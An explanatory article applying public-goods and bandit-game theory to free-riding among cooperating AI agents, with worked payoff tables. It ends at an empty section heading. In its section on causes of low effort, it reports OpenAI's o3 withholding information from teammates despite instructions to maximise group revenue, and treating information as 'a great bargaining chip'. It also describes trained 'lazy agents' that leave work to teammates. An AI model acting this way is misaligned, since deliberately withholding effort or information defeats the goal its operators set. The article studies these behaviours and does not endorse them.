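# Free-riding and effort withholding among cooperating AI agents

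## What does it mean for an AI agent to free-ride?

Free-riding, a term from economics, means contributing less than would be best for a group in order to save one's own effort while benefiting from other members' effort. Economists apply it to people who share something that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, such as flood defences. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, might also free-ride, because they often work in groups and read what the others have found.

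Suppose four companies each run a research agent to find out which battery materials are worth testing. The agents write to one shared report that all four companies read. Each agent has its own budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers charge for. An agent that spends its budget on searching papers and checking figures improves the report for everyone. If one agent spends nothing on the report, its company still gets the other three agents' findings and keeps its whole budget for private work. But if all four agents reason this way, the report will be nearly empty, which none of the companies wants.

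Real projects come close to this. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) proposed cq, an open system from Mozilla.ai in which coding agents at different firms record the pitfalls they meet, so that other agents need not use tokens rediscovering them. In one of Wilson's illustrations, an agent saves about 12,000 tokens and four minutes by looking up a quirk of a payment service that another agent had worked to discover. Wilson lists as an open question why commercial operators would contribute to a commons that helps their competitors, and points to Linux as a case where rivals do. The launch of the hosted version, *cq exchange*, did not test this, because any agent could query the public store but nobody outside Mozilla.ai could add to it yet. Austin Baggio describes a similar venture, autoresearch@home, in which agents run machine-learning experiments and post the results to a common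 memory. The main thing an agent can withhold there is computing time.

### What an agent can withhold

Researchers study two kinds of agent. One is the reinforcement learner. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account, in which the learner takes an action, the environment changes and the learner receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that raises its expected total reward. Its effort consists of the steps it takes, such as walking into an unmapped part of a maze or trying an option whose payoff is unknown. A step has a downside for the learner only if it lowers the reward, either directly or by using up time in which the learner could have earned more.

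A language-model agent acts by writing text, some of which calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Its effort consists of reasoning tokens, searches, test runs and the messages in which it passes on results. It can therefore fall short by gathering little information, or by gathering plenty and reporting little of it. Language-model agents are also not sharply distinct from reinforcement-learning agents, since developers use reinforcement learning to train language models. A language model's low effort in a team may come from its prompt or from rewards it received in training months earlier.

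### The linear public-goods game

The shared report is a public good: it benefits every member of the group, including those who did not help to produce it. Economists study the problem with a simple game, and Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, put a version of it to 41 language models. Four players start with 10 tokens each. (These are game tokens, like casino chips, and have nothing to do with text.) Each player decides how many to keep and how many to put in a group pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among the four. If $g_i$ is the contribution of player $i$, that player's payoff is

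$$u_i = 10 - g_i + \frac{2}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j .$$

Kumar and colleagues' full game adds a second pool with more players and a smaller multiplier, but the group pool alone shows the problem.

An agent that keeps a token has 1. If it contributes the token, the token becomes 2 in the pool and each of the four players receives 0.5. The private return, meaning what an agent gains from contributing one more unit, is 0.5, while the group receives 2. Contributing the token instead of keeping it therefore leaves the agent 0.5 worse off and the group 1 better off. Neither figure depends on what the other three players do, so the agent's beliefs about their generosity don't change the calculation.

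| Choices | Payoff to agent A | Payoff to each other agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 10 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A keeps 10, the others contribute 10 | 25 | 15 | 70 |
| A contributes 10, the others keep 10 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| All four keep 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Agent A earns more by keeping its tokens, whether the others contribute (25 rather than 20) or not (10 rather than 5). The bottom row is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. It is also the worst row for the group, which earns half of the 80 that full contribution would bring. Economists call this shortfall underprovision, meaning that the group's total effort is below the level that would maximise its benefit minus its costs. Here that level is 40 tokens in the pool, and the equilibrium level is zero.

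With $n$ players and a pool multiplied by $r$, each token contributed returns $r/n$ to its owner and $r$ to the group, so private and group interests conflict when $r$ is above 1 but $r/n$ is below 1. If four players' pool is multiplied by 5 instead of 2, the owner gets back 1.25 per token, and a selfish player contributes everything. Adding players to the doubled pool increases the temptation to free-ride, because with ten players the owner gets back only 0.2 per token while the group still gets 2.

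The game has an all-or-nothing answer because its payoffs are linear. In a real report, the first search is worth far more than the fiftieth. Economists' models of shared sampling include this decline, and in them a selfish group can gather some information, but less than would be best for the group. As in the simple game, an agent's effort brings a smaller return to the agent than to the group.

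Underprovision means that the agents' total contribution is too low, which someone who knew the costs and benefits could determine from a log of what each agent spent. Free-riding is an explanation of why the total is low, and it applies only if contributing has a private cost for the agent.

### Where a private cost comes from

A language model does not get tired or give up free time when it works. Whether running a search carries any penalty for it depends on how people have set it up.

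The most obvious cost of an agent's effort is the bill for its tokens. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues had teams of agents write scientific reports and charged $0.003 per thousand output tokens to imitate commercial prices, so 100,000 tokens cost 30 cents. If four users each pay a bill like that for one shared report, the users are in a public-goods game, and their agents are in it too if they act on their users' wish to save money. The incentive depends on who pays, though. In that experiment, all the teams drew on a single pool of credits, so each team's spending left less for the others. That kind of arrangement tempts a selfish agent to spend too much.

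Effort can require a sacrifice from an agent with a fixed token budget, because tokens used for searching are no longer available for anything else. In one experiment in *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) gave each agent 4,096 tokens a round, which it used both to decide whether to copy a peer and to act. Each agent earned reward only from its own task, so it had a private use for its scarce tokens. Some agents deliberated for so long that they had no tokens left to act. Agents built on Qwen3-14B completed an action in 81% of rounds when they could observe peers, against 98% when they worked alone. If an agent has no private use for its tokens, a budget limits its effort but doesn't make that effort a sacrifice. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four copies of one language model each held part of the facts needed for a decision and could transfer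 their token budgets to one another, and most gave their budget away.

Training can also put a price on effort. Developers who want shorter answers often subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes the usual objective as

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) - \beta\,|\tau|\right],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the task, $|\tau|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\beta$ is the price of a token. With $\beta$ at 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens of checking cost 0.1, and the model learns to do the checking only where it raises the expected task reward by more than that. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, lists a length penalty among the rewards for both reasoning and agent tasks. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) cites methods that penalise an agent's total token use over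 many turns, mainly on simple jobs such as web search, which happens to be the work that a shared report needs. A model that trains alone under such a penalty is not free-riding, because it gets the whole benefit of its tokens as well as the whole cost. The worry is that the thrift persists when the model later joins a group and most of the benefit goes to others. That is plausible, but the existence of the penalties does not establish it.

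Finally, a prompt can create a private interest. If a language model is instructed to maximize its own score in a game, the game tokens have value to it only because of that instruction. Much of the evidence on language models and free-riding comes from games of this sort. It shows how a model behaves under incentives described to it, so it is more informative about agents with similar instructions than about agents in general.

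### Agents with one owner and one goal

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and the effort took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI paid for all of it and wanted a single result, a solution to the problem. Some of those agents may well have done very little. If so, OpenAI wasted money, but no agent gained by making another worse off.

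If every player's payoff in the game were instead the group total, $40 + \sum_j g_j$, contributing a token would add 1 to every player's payoff, including the contributor's, and keeping it would add nothing. Full contribution would then be the equilibrium. Du and colleagues call a setting with one common reward "cooperative" and a setting with partly conflicting individual rewards "mixed-motive". Only the mixed-motive setting has a conflict of interest in the economic sense.

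Agents can also share the penalty for effort. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four language-model agents on a single team reward that every agent received in full. A failed team got 0, and a successful team got 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25, which depended on the share of its total token allowance it had used. An agent that used its entire allowance therefore lowered every member's reward by 0.0625 if the team succeeded. An agent could not avoid this penalty by leaving the work to a teammate, because the teammate's token use lowered everyone's reward equally. Jha, Faria and colleagues applied the penalty only to successful teams because penalizing failed teams would have rewarded losing teams for quitting early.

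The common goal matters more here than the common owner. In a control condition, the same researchers rewarded each agent for its own success, and they report that this created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation, even though one laboratory ran every agent. Separate owners still make divergent goals more likely, and *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) notes that language-model agents increasingly act together across systems run by different parties.

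### Four reasons for low effort

An agent may do little in a group to avoid a burden that it alone would bear, or for unrelated reasons, and the literature often doesn't distinguish the two. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, has a single entry for "free-riding / lazy agent" and lists it under shared reward, even though agents in that setting have no conflicting interests. Psychology has a similarly broad term, social loafing, for a drop in a person's effort in a group, whatever the cause.

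If a private incentive causes an agent to withhold effort, changing that incentive should change how much it searches. With the same task and teammates, the agent should search more if searching requires it to give up less, or if its private return from searching rises above 1.

A weak training signal can cause free-riding in a different way. Du and colleagues describe a team in which one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, and both receive the same reward. Working out which agent earned the reward is the problem of credit assignment. The training method in the s3 system avoids this problem by giving every token that any member writes the same credit, based on how the team did against other attempts at the same problem. An idle member of a winning team is therefore reinforced along with the rest. Over many attempts the idleness should die out if teams with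 idlers lose more often, but the correction is faint where one member's effort seldom changes the result. This can produce a lazy agent, one that has learned to do little while its teammates do the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found lazy agents among language models that reason together and traced them to the form of the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so making tokens cheaper would not fix the problem.

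Agents that defer to or imitate their peers make less independent effort, but they do not necessarily use fewer resources. In Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques's experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs. When the Qwen agents could see one another's choices, they tried fewer distinct options for much of the run but used more tokens than agents working alone. This would be odd if they were trying to save effort. Hiding peers' choices is the natural way to test whether deference or imitation is reducing independent effort.

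The remaining possibility is that the agent cannot do the work, or that the group cannot organise it. Running the same agent on the same task without teammates can detect the first problem but reveals little about the second. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates inability from unwillingness more cleanly. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed to complete tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. They then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request and the model only had to ask for information and submit tasks, OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the best possible output. It reached 15% when software made the requests and the model only had to answer them. GPT-4.1-mini reached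 14% and 30% on the same two tests, which looks much more like inability.

The o3 result fits none of the four causes well. The model could do the work and gained nothing by withholding. Yet 39% of its private reasoning notes explicitly discussed withholding or leverage, even though the environment had no market, and in one note o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". This is not free-riding by the economic definition, because o3 would have lost nothing by cooperating. Counting only the messages o3 sent would not distinguish its behavior from free-riding.

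## How much shared information does public-goods theory say a group will gather?

In a simple statistical model of shared information, each additional measurement improves the group's estimate less than the last. Suppose the four battery agents all want to know the average capacity of a new material, and each can run simulations that give noisy measurements of it. A single measurement has an average squared error of σ², its variance. If the agents pool M independent measurements and take the mean, the variance falls to σ²/M. Averaging ten measurements therefore removes 90% of the variance of a single one, and adding another ten removes only 5 percentage points more.

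Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, used this set-up to study free-riding among organisations that share data. Let agent i take $m_i$ samples at a cost of c each, and let v be the harm that one unit of variance does to it. (Chen and colleagues set v to 1.) The agent's loss is

$$L_i = \frac{v\sigma^2}{M} + c\,m_i, \qquad M = \sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j .$$

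### Where a selfish group stops

One more sample reduces the agent's own loss from error by about $v\sigma^2/M^2$ and costs it c. A self-interested agent keeps sampling as long as that reduction is worth more than c. It therefore stops when the two are equal, which happens at

$$M_{\text{selfish}} = \sigma\sqrt{v/c}.$$

The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula. An agent's benefit depends on the size of the pool, regardless of who filled it, so an agent adds nothing if its peers have already gathered the amount the formula gives.

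A planner who wanted the lowest total loss would count the benefit to all n agents. The group's loss is $nv\sigma^2/M + cM$, which is smallest at

$$M_{\text{group}} = \sigma\sqrt{nv/c}.$$

This is √n times the selfish total. In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson gave the general rule that a society should supply a public good until its marginal benefit, summed over everyone who enjoys it, equals its marginal cost. Each selfish agent counts only its own benefit.

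Take σ² = 3600, v = c = 1 and four agents.

| Arrangement | Samples each agent takes | Samples each agent can use | Loss from error | Cost of sampling | Total loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Pooled, selfish agents | 15 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Pooled, best for the group | 30 | 120 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Each of these agents takes 15 samples, 75% fewer than the 60 it would take without teammates (its solo baseline). The drop from 60 to 30 is an efficient saving, because a planner acting in everyone's interest would also choose it. Only the drop from 30 to 15 is free-riding. An experiment that finds agents searching less in a group than alone therefore also needs an estimate of the group optimum to show free-riding.

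The selfish agents are also much better off than they would be alone, with a loss of 75 instead of 120. Free-riding takes away only a quarter of the 60 points that sharing could have saved each of them.

If the agents agree to take 30 each and three of them keep to the agreement, the fourth does best by taking none. It then loses 3600/90 = 40 instead of 60, while each of the other three loses 70. Chen and colleagues show that an agent gains by skipping its share in this way whenever there are three or more agents. The others could cut off an agent that skips, but copying data is free, so once the samples exist the group does best if everybody can use them. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) describes this tension and proposes contracts, agreed before anyone collects data, under which an agent's access depends on the data it collects itself.

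The model determines the total number of samples but not how the agents divide them. Four agents taking 15 samples each are in equilibrium, and so are one agent taking 60 and three taking none. In the second case, the working agent's loss is 120, the same as it would be alone, so it has no reason to stop. A log in which one agent does all the sampling is therefore as consistent with the theory as one in which all four share it.

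Agents also search less when they already have information. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022), which deals with parties that train a model jointly on their separate data, shows that an agent given some free data will reduce its own collection by exactly that amount. If the battery agents' report already held 40 measurements, the selfish group would gather 20 more instead of 60. A planner would make the same cut, from 120 to 80, so an agent that searches less because the shared store already holds data may be behaving well.

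All these numbers apply to samples that are independent and equally useful. If four agents read the same few papers, the repeat readings add nothing to the shared information, so counting searches overstates how much the group has learned.

### Does free-riding get worse in larger groups?

Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests" (quoted in Esteban and Ray 2001, *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*). In the same passage, he claimed that a larger group falls further short of the best supply of a collective good and is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount. Only the claim about the shortfall holds in the sampling model.

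| Agents | Selfish total | Best total | Selfish samples per agent | Best samples per agent | Selfish loss per agent | Best loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 120 | 15 | 30 | 75 | 60 |
| 16 | 60 | 240 | 3.75 | 15 | 63.75 | 30 |
| 100 | 60 | 600 | 0.6 | 6 | 60.6 | 12 |

A selfish group gathers 60 samples whether it has four members or 100, but that is half of what it should gather with four and a tenth with 100. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reached the same result for teams whose combined effort keeps a computer system running. With identical members, the equilibrium total stays constant as the team grows, while the best total rises. The table also shows that effort per agent can't identify free-riding unless group size is taken into account, since 15 samples per agent is too few in a group of four but optimal in a group of sixteen.

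The total stays constant because each additional sample is as burdensome as the last. Esteban and Ray point out that effort often becomes more burdensome as a person supplies more of it. A day has only 24 hours, so each extra hour given to a common cause takes away a more valuable private one. The same can hold for an agent with a fixed token budget and a task of its own, whereas at a flat rate per token, each additional token costs the same.

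If each agent's m-th sample costs m/60 instead of 1, an agent alone still takes 60 samples. Four selfish agents gather about 95 in total, because each has an incentive to take a few low-cost samples, while the best total is about 151. The selfish total grows as the cube root of the number of agents, and so does the ratio of the best total to the selfish one. A hundred selfish agents gather about 279 samples and fall short of the best total by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 when every sample costs 1.

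Esteban and Ray prove a stronger result about groups that compete for a prize. If the total cost of effort rises at least quadratically, as in this example, a larger group is more likely to win, even when its members divide the prize among themselves. If costs rise more slowly, the larger group is still more likely to win if enough of the prize is public, meaning that one member's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. Whether Olson's pessimism about large groups is justified therefore depends on how steeply costs rise and how much of the prize is public.

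The theory also has a well-known problem when applied to people. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the standard model the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. He concluded that the model fails to match even the broadest facts about charity, and that a better one needs motives for giving other than wanting the good supplied. The calculations above describe what agents would do if they cared only about their own losses, but the mathematics doesn't rule out other motives in a language model that has learned from human writing.

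### Unequal stakes and unequal costs

Companies that share a report will rarely value it equally. Suppose that agent A suffers four times as much from error as the other three, so that its v is 4. Working alone, A would gather 120 samples and each of the others would gather 60. Once A has gathered 120, the others have no reason to add more. In equilibrium, A therefore gathers all the samples and has a loss of 240, the same as if it had no partners. The others lose 30 each, down from the 120 each would lose working alone.

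That is hard on A but better for the group than dividing the same stakes equally, because one member with a strong interest can supply much of a public good alone. The four agents' stakes add up to 7, so the best total is about 159 samples. If each had a stake of 1.75, they would gather only about 79.

Differences in cost create another kind of waste. Varian shows that with pooled effort, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, whereas a planner would give it to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, who may be a different member. Suppose agent B pays half as much per sample as A and has a stake of 1. In practice, B might be a company with a large discount on tokens and only a passing interest in batteries. B would want about 85 samples on its own, so it still leaves the job to A, which gathers 120 at full price. The planner would have B gather about 224 at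 half price, so the group ends up with too little information and pays too much for it.

If agents have limited resources, the division of work is no longer arbitrary. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) analysed a model in which people divide their wealth between private consumption and a public good. Under weak assumptions, it has exactly one equilibrium. Moving a small amount of wealth from one contributor to another doesn't change the total supply, because the loser gives less and the gainer makes up the difference. Larger transfers change who contributes, and then the total changes too. For agents with private tasks and token budgets, this suggests that moving 1,000 tokens from one contributor to another should leave the report as well researched as before if the first was contributing more than 1,000, so giving a bigger budget to the agent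 that seems most diligent may achieve very little.

Agents can also differ in what they are able to find, and free-riding may then make the group gather too many samples. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives an example with two agents, Alice and Bob, who must both see two kinds of data point to reach a required accuracy. Each easily finds the kind that the other rarely finds. If they share, one sample from each is enough. If Bob free-rides, Alice has to keep drawing until she finds her rare kind. If that kind turns up once in a thousand draws, Bob saves one sample and Alice has to draw about a thousand. This example also has an efficient equilibrium, but the paper shows that in other cases even the equilibrium with the fewest samples can need far more than a planner would. The sampling model gives too little effort because its agents can settle for a worse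 estimate. Alice and Bob must reach a fixed accuracy, so free-riding can raise their total effort, and high token use would not show that every agent had contributed.

### When one search is enough

Some questions need to be answered only once. If one agent establishes that a battery material is toxic, a second search adds nothing. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem. Each of n agents decides whether to search without knowing what the others will do. A search takes effort worth c and gives every member a benefit of b, which is larger than c. An agent on its own would therefore always search, but each agent in a group would prefer that another member did it.

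The game has n equilibria in which one particular agent searches and the rest don't, but Diekmann (1993) notes that players can't usually reach them without coordination. Copies of one language model with the same prompt have nothing to tell them which copy should go, unless somebody numbers them. The natural benchmark for them is an equilibrium in which every agent skips the search with the same probability q. As *Let George Do It* notes, there is only one. An agent will leave its choice to chance only if searching and skipping pay the same on average:

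$$b - c = b\left(1 - q^{\,n-1}\right).$$

On the left is the payoff from searching. On the right is the payoff from skipping, which is b unless all n − 1 of the others skip as well. Solving gives $q = (c/b)^{1/(n-1)}$, so the chance that nobody searches is

$$q^{\,n} = (c/b)^{\,n/(n-1)}.$$

With c/b = 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Agents | Chance that a given agent searches | Nobody searches | Exactly one searches | Two or more search |
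|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 4 | 37% | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |

Here a larger group is more likely to gather nothing, although the risk levels off at c/b, whereas in the sampling model group size did not change the amount gathered. At every group size above, the group is also more likely to duplicate the search than to leave it undone. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that the chance of inaction still rises with group size when only one of the volunteers has to do the job, so a dispatcher who eliminates duplicate searches would not remove the problem. Experiments with human players have generally not confirmed this effect of group size, so it needs to be tested in AI agents.

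The agents gain nothing from sharing in this equilibrium. Searching and skipping have the same expected payoff, so each agent expects b − c, which is what it would get alone. If b is 4 and c is 1, each expects 3. Naming one agent to search would give that agent 3 and every other agent 4. The named agent would search without any payment, because searching is its best choice once it expects the others to stay idle. Assigning work this way would not solve the problem in the pooled-sampling group, where an agent told to take 30 samples still does better by taking fewer.

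### When the weakest contributor sets the result

Now suppose that each agent checks one link in a chain of reasoning, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the least-checked link. Replace M in the loss formula with the smallest contribution:

$$L_i = \frac{v\sigma^2}{\min(m_1,\dots,m_n)} + c\,m_i.$$

With the same numbers, if everyone else takes 60 samples, an agent does best by also taking 60. Taking 30 would save it 30 in sampling costs but add 60 to its own loss from error. An agent gains nothing here by leaving the work to others, because their effort can't replace its own.

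Yet the group can still do badly. If everyone else takes 20, an agent's best choice is also 20, since any extra checks on its own link would be wasted. Every agent then loses 200 instead of 120. Any common level up to 60 is an equilibrium, and with identical agents the highest of these is also the group optimum. Varian shows that this holds for any number of agents. A group stuck at 20 has a coordination failure, because each agent would do more if it expected the others to do the same.

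Cheaper tokens would make the pooled-sampling group gather more, but they give a chain-checking group stuck at 20 no reason to change. Such a group needs a shared expectation, and letting the agents act in turn can create one. Varian finds that when one agent moves first and the other can see its choice, the only equilibrium is the best one, in which the first takes 60 and the second matches it.

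With pooled effort, the same visibility can lower the total but cannot raise it. Suppose one of two agents would gather 66 samples alone and the other 60. If they choose at the same time, the keener agent gathers 66. If the keener agent goes first, it can gather none, knowing that its partner will then gather 60.

When agents differ, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable a chain is. Adding members at random therefore tends to make a chain less reliable, whereas a pool benefits because a new member may have a higher ratio than the existing ones.

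### A model in which agents can buy information and share it

All these calculations assume that agents have worked out their best response. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) instead let behaviour evolve in a simulated population whose members tend to copy those who earn more. Groups of eight faced a possible disaster. Each member could contribute a tenth of its endowment, and if enough members contributed, every member kept what it had left. If too few did, each lost its endowment with a probability called the risk. Nobody knew how many contributors the group needed, but any member could pay a hundredth of its endowment to find out.

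In one version, whatever a member bought became known to its whole group. "Buyers" paid for the information and contributed if the group needed at least four contributors. "Information free-riders" never paid. They followed the same rule if someone in their group had bought the information, and otherwise contributed nothing. Other members always contributed, never contributed, or bought the information but didn't contribute.

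When buyers shared their information, the population switched to widespread cooperation at a lower level of risk than when they kept it to themselves, because one informed member could coordinate everybody who was willing to respond. Buyers and information free-riders coexisted. Below the switching point, buyers earned less than free-riders, much as in the volunteer's dilemma. Above it, buyers came to earn more, because their groups were always informed, while a free-rider sometimes landed in a group with no buyer. It was then uninformed and did nothing, which became more dangerous as the risk rose.

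That last result qualifies the simple theory, in which free-riders never do worse than the members who supply them. It occurs because free-riders in the model never buy information, even when nobody else has. The model leaves out a cleverer strategy, which is to check whether anyone else has bought information and buy it only if nobody has.

When members could not share, cheap information made groups more successful at almost every level of risk, but information that cost as much as a contribution made them less successful. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that information can never be worth more to its buyer than a contribution costs, because an uninformed member can always contribute anyway and waste at most that contribution. Few members bought information at the higher price.

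The researchers then placed 100 members on a network where neighbours could relay information to each other. Relaying raised the success rate while reducing the number of buyers in several conditions, most clearly when the number of contributors needed was often high. Random errors in the relayed messages did little harm. Deliberately false messages did more harm, especially where buyers were scarce, because each buyer sends out a true message that competes with the false one. False information reached 35% of the population when fewer than 5% were buyers, but only 6% when more than 15% were. In a network that contains liars, some duplicate purchases therefore protect the members who never check anything themselves, although the static models treat a second purchase of the same fact as waste.

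## What changes when agents explore over time and can watch one another?

In the sampling model, each agent decides once how much to gather. Agents that write to a live report can decide again after every result, and what one agent tries may change what the others try next. Economists study this situation with the two-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option, whose reward it knows, and a risky option, whose value it can learn only by trying it.

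A battery company's agent might earn a steady income by refining an established material, or it might spend the same hours on an untested family of compounds. If it tries the new compounds, it gives up the steady income, but if the agents share their results, all four companies learn from them. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analysed bandit problems in which players learn from one another's trials. It found a free-rider problem, since each player would rather wait for somebody else's results. It also found an opposing "encouragement effect", in which a player may explore more now because its results could lead others to explore sooner, and it will then learn from their results.

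### The belief at which agents give up

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) simplifies the problem enough to solve it exactly. Each agent chooses between a safe option, which pays s per month, and a risky option, which is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. A bad risky option never pays. A good one pays lump sums at random times, on average λ times per month of use, for an average income of g per month, which is more than s. Everybody sees every choice and every result, so one success proves to all the agents that the risky option is good, and they switch to it permanently. Until then, the probability p that they assign to the option being good falls the longer they use it.

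Suppose a lone agent is considering one last brief try. Trying costs it s − gp per month in expected income. The chance of a success is λp per month, and a success raises its income from s to g for good, which is worth (g − s)/r today if r is its discount rate. The agent should give up when the two sides are equal:

$$s - gp = \frac{\lambda p\,(g-s)}{r}.$$

A team of N agents that wants the highest total income would count the benefit to every member, so it multiplies the right-hand side by N. Solving for p gives the belief at which exploration should stop:

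$$p^* = \frac{\mu s}{(\mu+1)(g-s)+\mu s}, \qquad \mu = \frac{r}{N\lambda}.$$

If s = 1, g = 2 and r = λ = 1, a lone agent stops at a belief of 1/3, and a team of four should continue until its belief falls to 1/6. These values keep the numbers round but make the agents very impatient.

| Belief that the option is good | Cost of trying, per month | Expected gain to the agent that tries | Expected gain to all four |
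|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

At a belief of 1/4, the group's benefit from trying the compounds is twice the cost, but the agent that tries them gets a benefit of only half the cost. A self-interested agent therefore stops too early. Keller and colleagues prove that if agents base their choices only on the current shared belief, no equilibrium is efficient. In the only equilibrium where all agents behave alike, they stop exploring at the same belief as a lone agent would, however many agents there are.

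Having peers doesn't make an agent explore longer than it would alone. Encouragement works only if a pioneer's results can prompt others to explore and the pioneer can still learn from what they find. Here, only a success could lead the others to resume exploring, and a success settles the question, so the pioneer would have nothing left to learn from them. The last agent still exploring therefore expects no more useful information from its peers and faces the same decision as an agent on its own.

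If the agents start at a belief of 1/2, the early stop has the following consequences.

| Arrangement | Total exploration before giving up | Exploration per agent | Chance of abandoning a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.69 months | 0.69 months | 50% |
| Four selfish agents | 0.69 months | 0.17 months | 50% |
| Four cooperating agents | 1.61 months | 0.40 months | 20% |

As in the sampling model, adding selfish agents leaves total effort unchanged, while the optimal total grows with the group. A cooperating team of 100 would persist until its belief that the option is good fell to about 1%, and it would abandon a good option about one time in a hundred. A hundred selfish agents would still abandon a good option half the time. Part of each agent's drop in effort is again efficient, namely the fall from 0.69 months to 0.40.

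Selfish agents also explore too slowly. In the symmetric equilibrium of this example, all four work on the compounds full-time only while their belief is above about 0.48. At 0.40, each gives the compounds less than 5% of its time, so together they explore at less than a fifth of the speed of a lone agent, which would work on them full-time. Each waits for the others to explore, and the belief slowly approaches 1/3 but never reaches it.

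Agents can explore faster by taking turns. Keller and colleagues found equilibria in which one agent explores while the others wait, and then they swap. If each agent switches roles a finite number of times, the total exploration is the same as before, but it happens faster, especially if the agents share the burden more equally. They can't leave all the solo exploring to one agent. With two agents, the one that waits has better prospects than the one that explores, so at a slightly more optimistic belief it would explore whatever its partner did. Its partner would then prefer to wait, so the roles have to swap at least once.

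### When agents can punish a shirker

The result depends on how much a single success reveals. If a bad option also pays out sometimes, but less often than a good one, a success makes the agents more hopeful without proving that the option is good, so they can still learn from one another's trials. Keller and Rady (2010) showed in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* that, in this kind of game, the encouragement effect returns in every equilibrium where agents respond only to their shared belief. The result also depends on impatience. When Keller and Rady (2020) removed discounting and gave players a small, steady flow of free information in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, free-riding remained but the encouragement effect disappeared.

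The encouragement effect can be very small. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) gives an example with five players in which a good option pays out five times as often as a bad one. A lone player stops exploring when its belief that the option is good falls to 0.455. In the symmetric equilibrium, encouragement lowers this threshold to 0.450, still far above the efficient threshold of 0.270.

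Hörner and colleagues' main contribution is to let players respond to one another's past conduct as well as to the current belief. In one arrangement, everybody explores, and if any agent skips its share, all the others stop. When the belief lies between the team's threshold and a lone agent's, this threat is credible because no agent wants to explore if the others have stopped. Each agent's choice then determines whether the whole group continues. The agent therefore weighs the information from everyone's trials against what it gives up to run its own, which is the same comparison a planner would make.

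The threat to stop exploring must also remain believable after good news. If results fluctuate continuously, as daily measurements might, good news arrives in small steps, and stopping remains a believable response. Hörner and colleagues prove that fully efficient equilibria then exist if the agents can revise their choices often enough. When news comes only as occasional successes, the outcome depends on how much each success changes the agents' belief. In the five-player case, agents in the best equilibrium stop exploring at a belief of 0.399, which is better than 0.450 but far from 0.270.

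In the exponential bandit, punishment can't lower the threshold at all. After a success, everyone adopts the good option regardless of who shirked, and without one the group was about to stop anyway. The best equilibrium for the four battery agents therefore still ends at 1/3, although they can explore at almost full speed until they get there. (Keller and colleagues did construct equilibria that come close to 1/6, in which agents take ever shorter turns, infinitely many of them. Hörner and colleagues point out that these have no counterpart when players act at separate moments, as software does.)

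These theorems show that good equilibria exist, but not that agents will find one, and the same game also has equilibria in which players do no better than they would alone. The theorems also require that the players be identical and that each see what the others do and earn. In a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein, which Hörner and colleagues discuss, people playing the exponential bandit took turns instead of settling on the best equilibrium. AI agents would need, at minimum, a record of who explored and when, since agents that read only the current findings can't tell who shirked.

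### Hiding results while showing choices

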